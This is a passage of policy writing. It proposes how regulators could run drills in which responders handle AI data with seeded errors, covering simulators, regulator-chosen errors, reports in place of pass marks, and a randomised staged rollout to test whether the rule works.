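A narrow rule could be written to reduce the other problems. Regulators could allow simulators, so that no company has to put false data into live work. They could supply some of the seeded errors, so that companies can't choose only easy ones. They could require each company to report what it found and what it changed, rather than to reach a pass mark. They could also promise that an honest report of a poor result would not by itself lead to a penalty.

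A regulator could also produce some of the missing evidence by introducing the rule in stages. It could randomly choose half of the affected organisations to start a year before the rest. After that year, outside evaluators would give responders from both halves the same new scenarios, with sound, false and missing AI data. If the early starters did no better, the regulator could drop the rule before the other half had spent anything on it.
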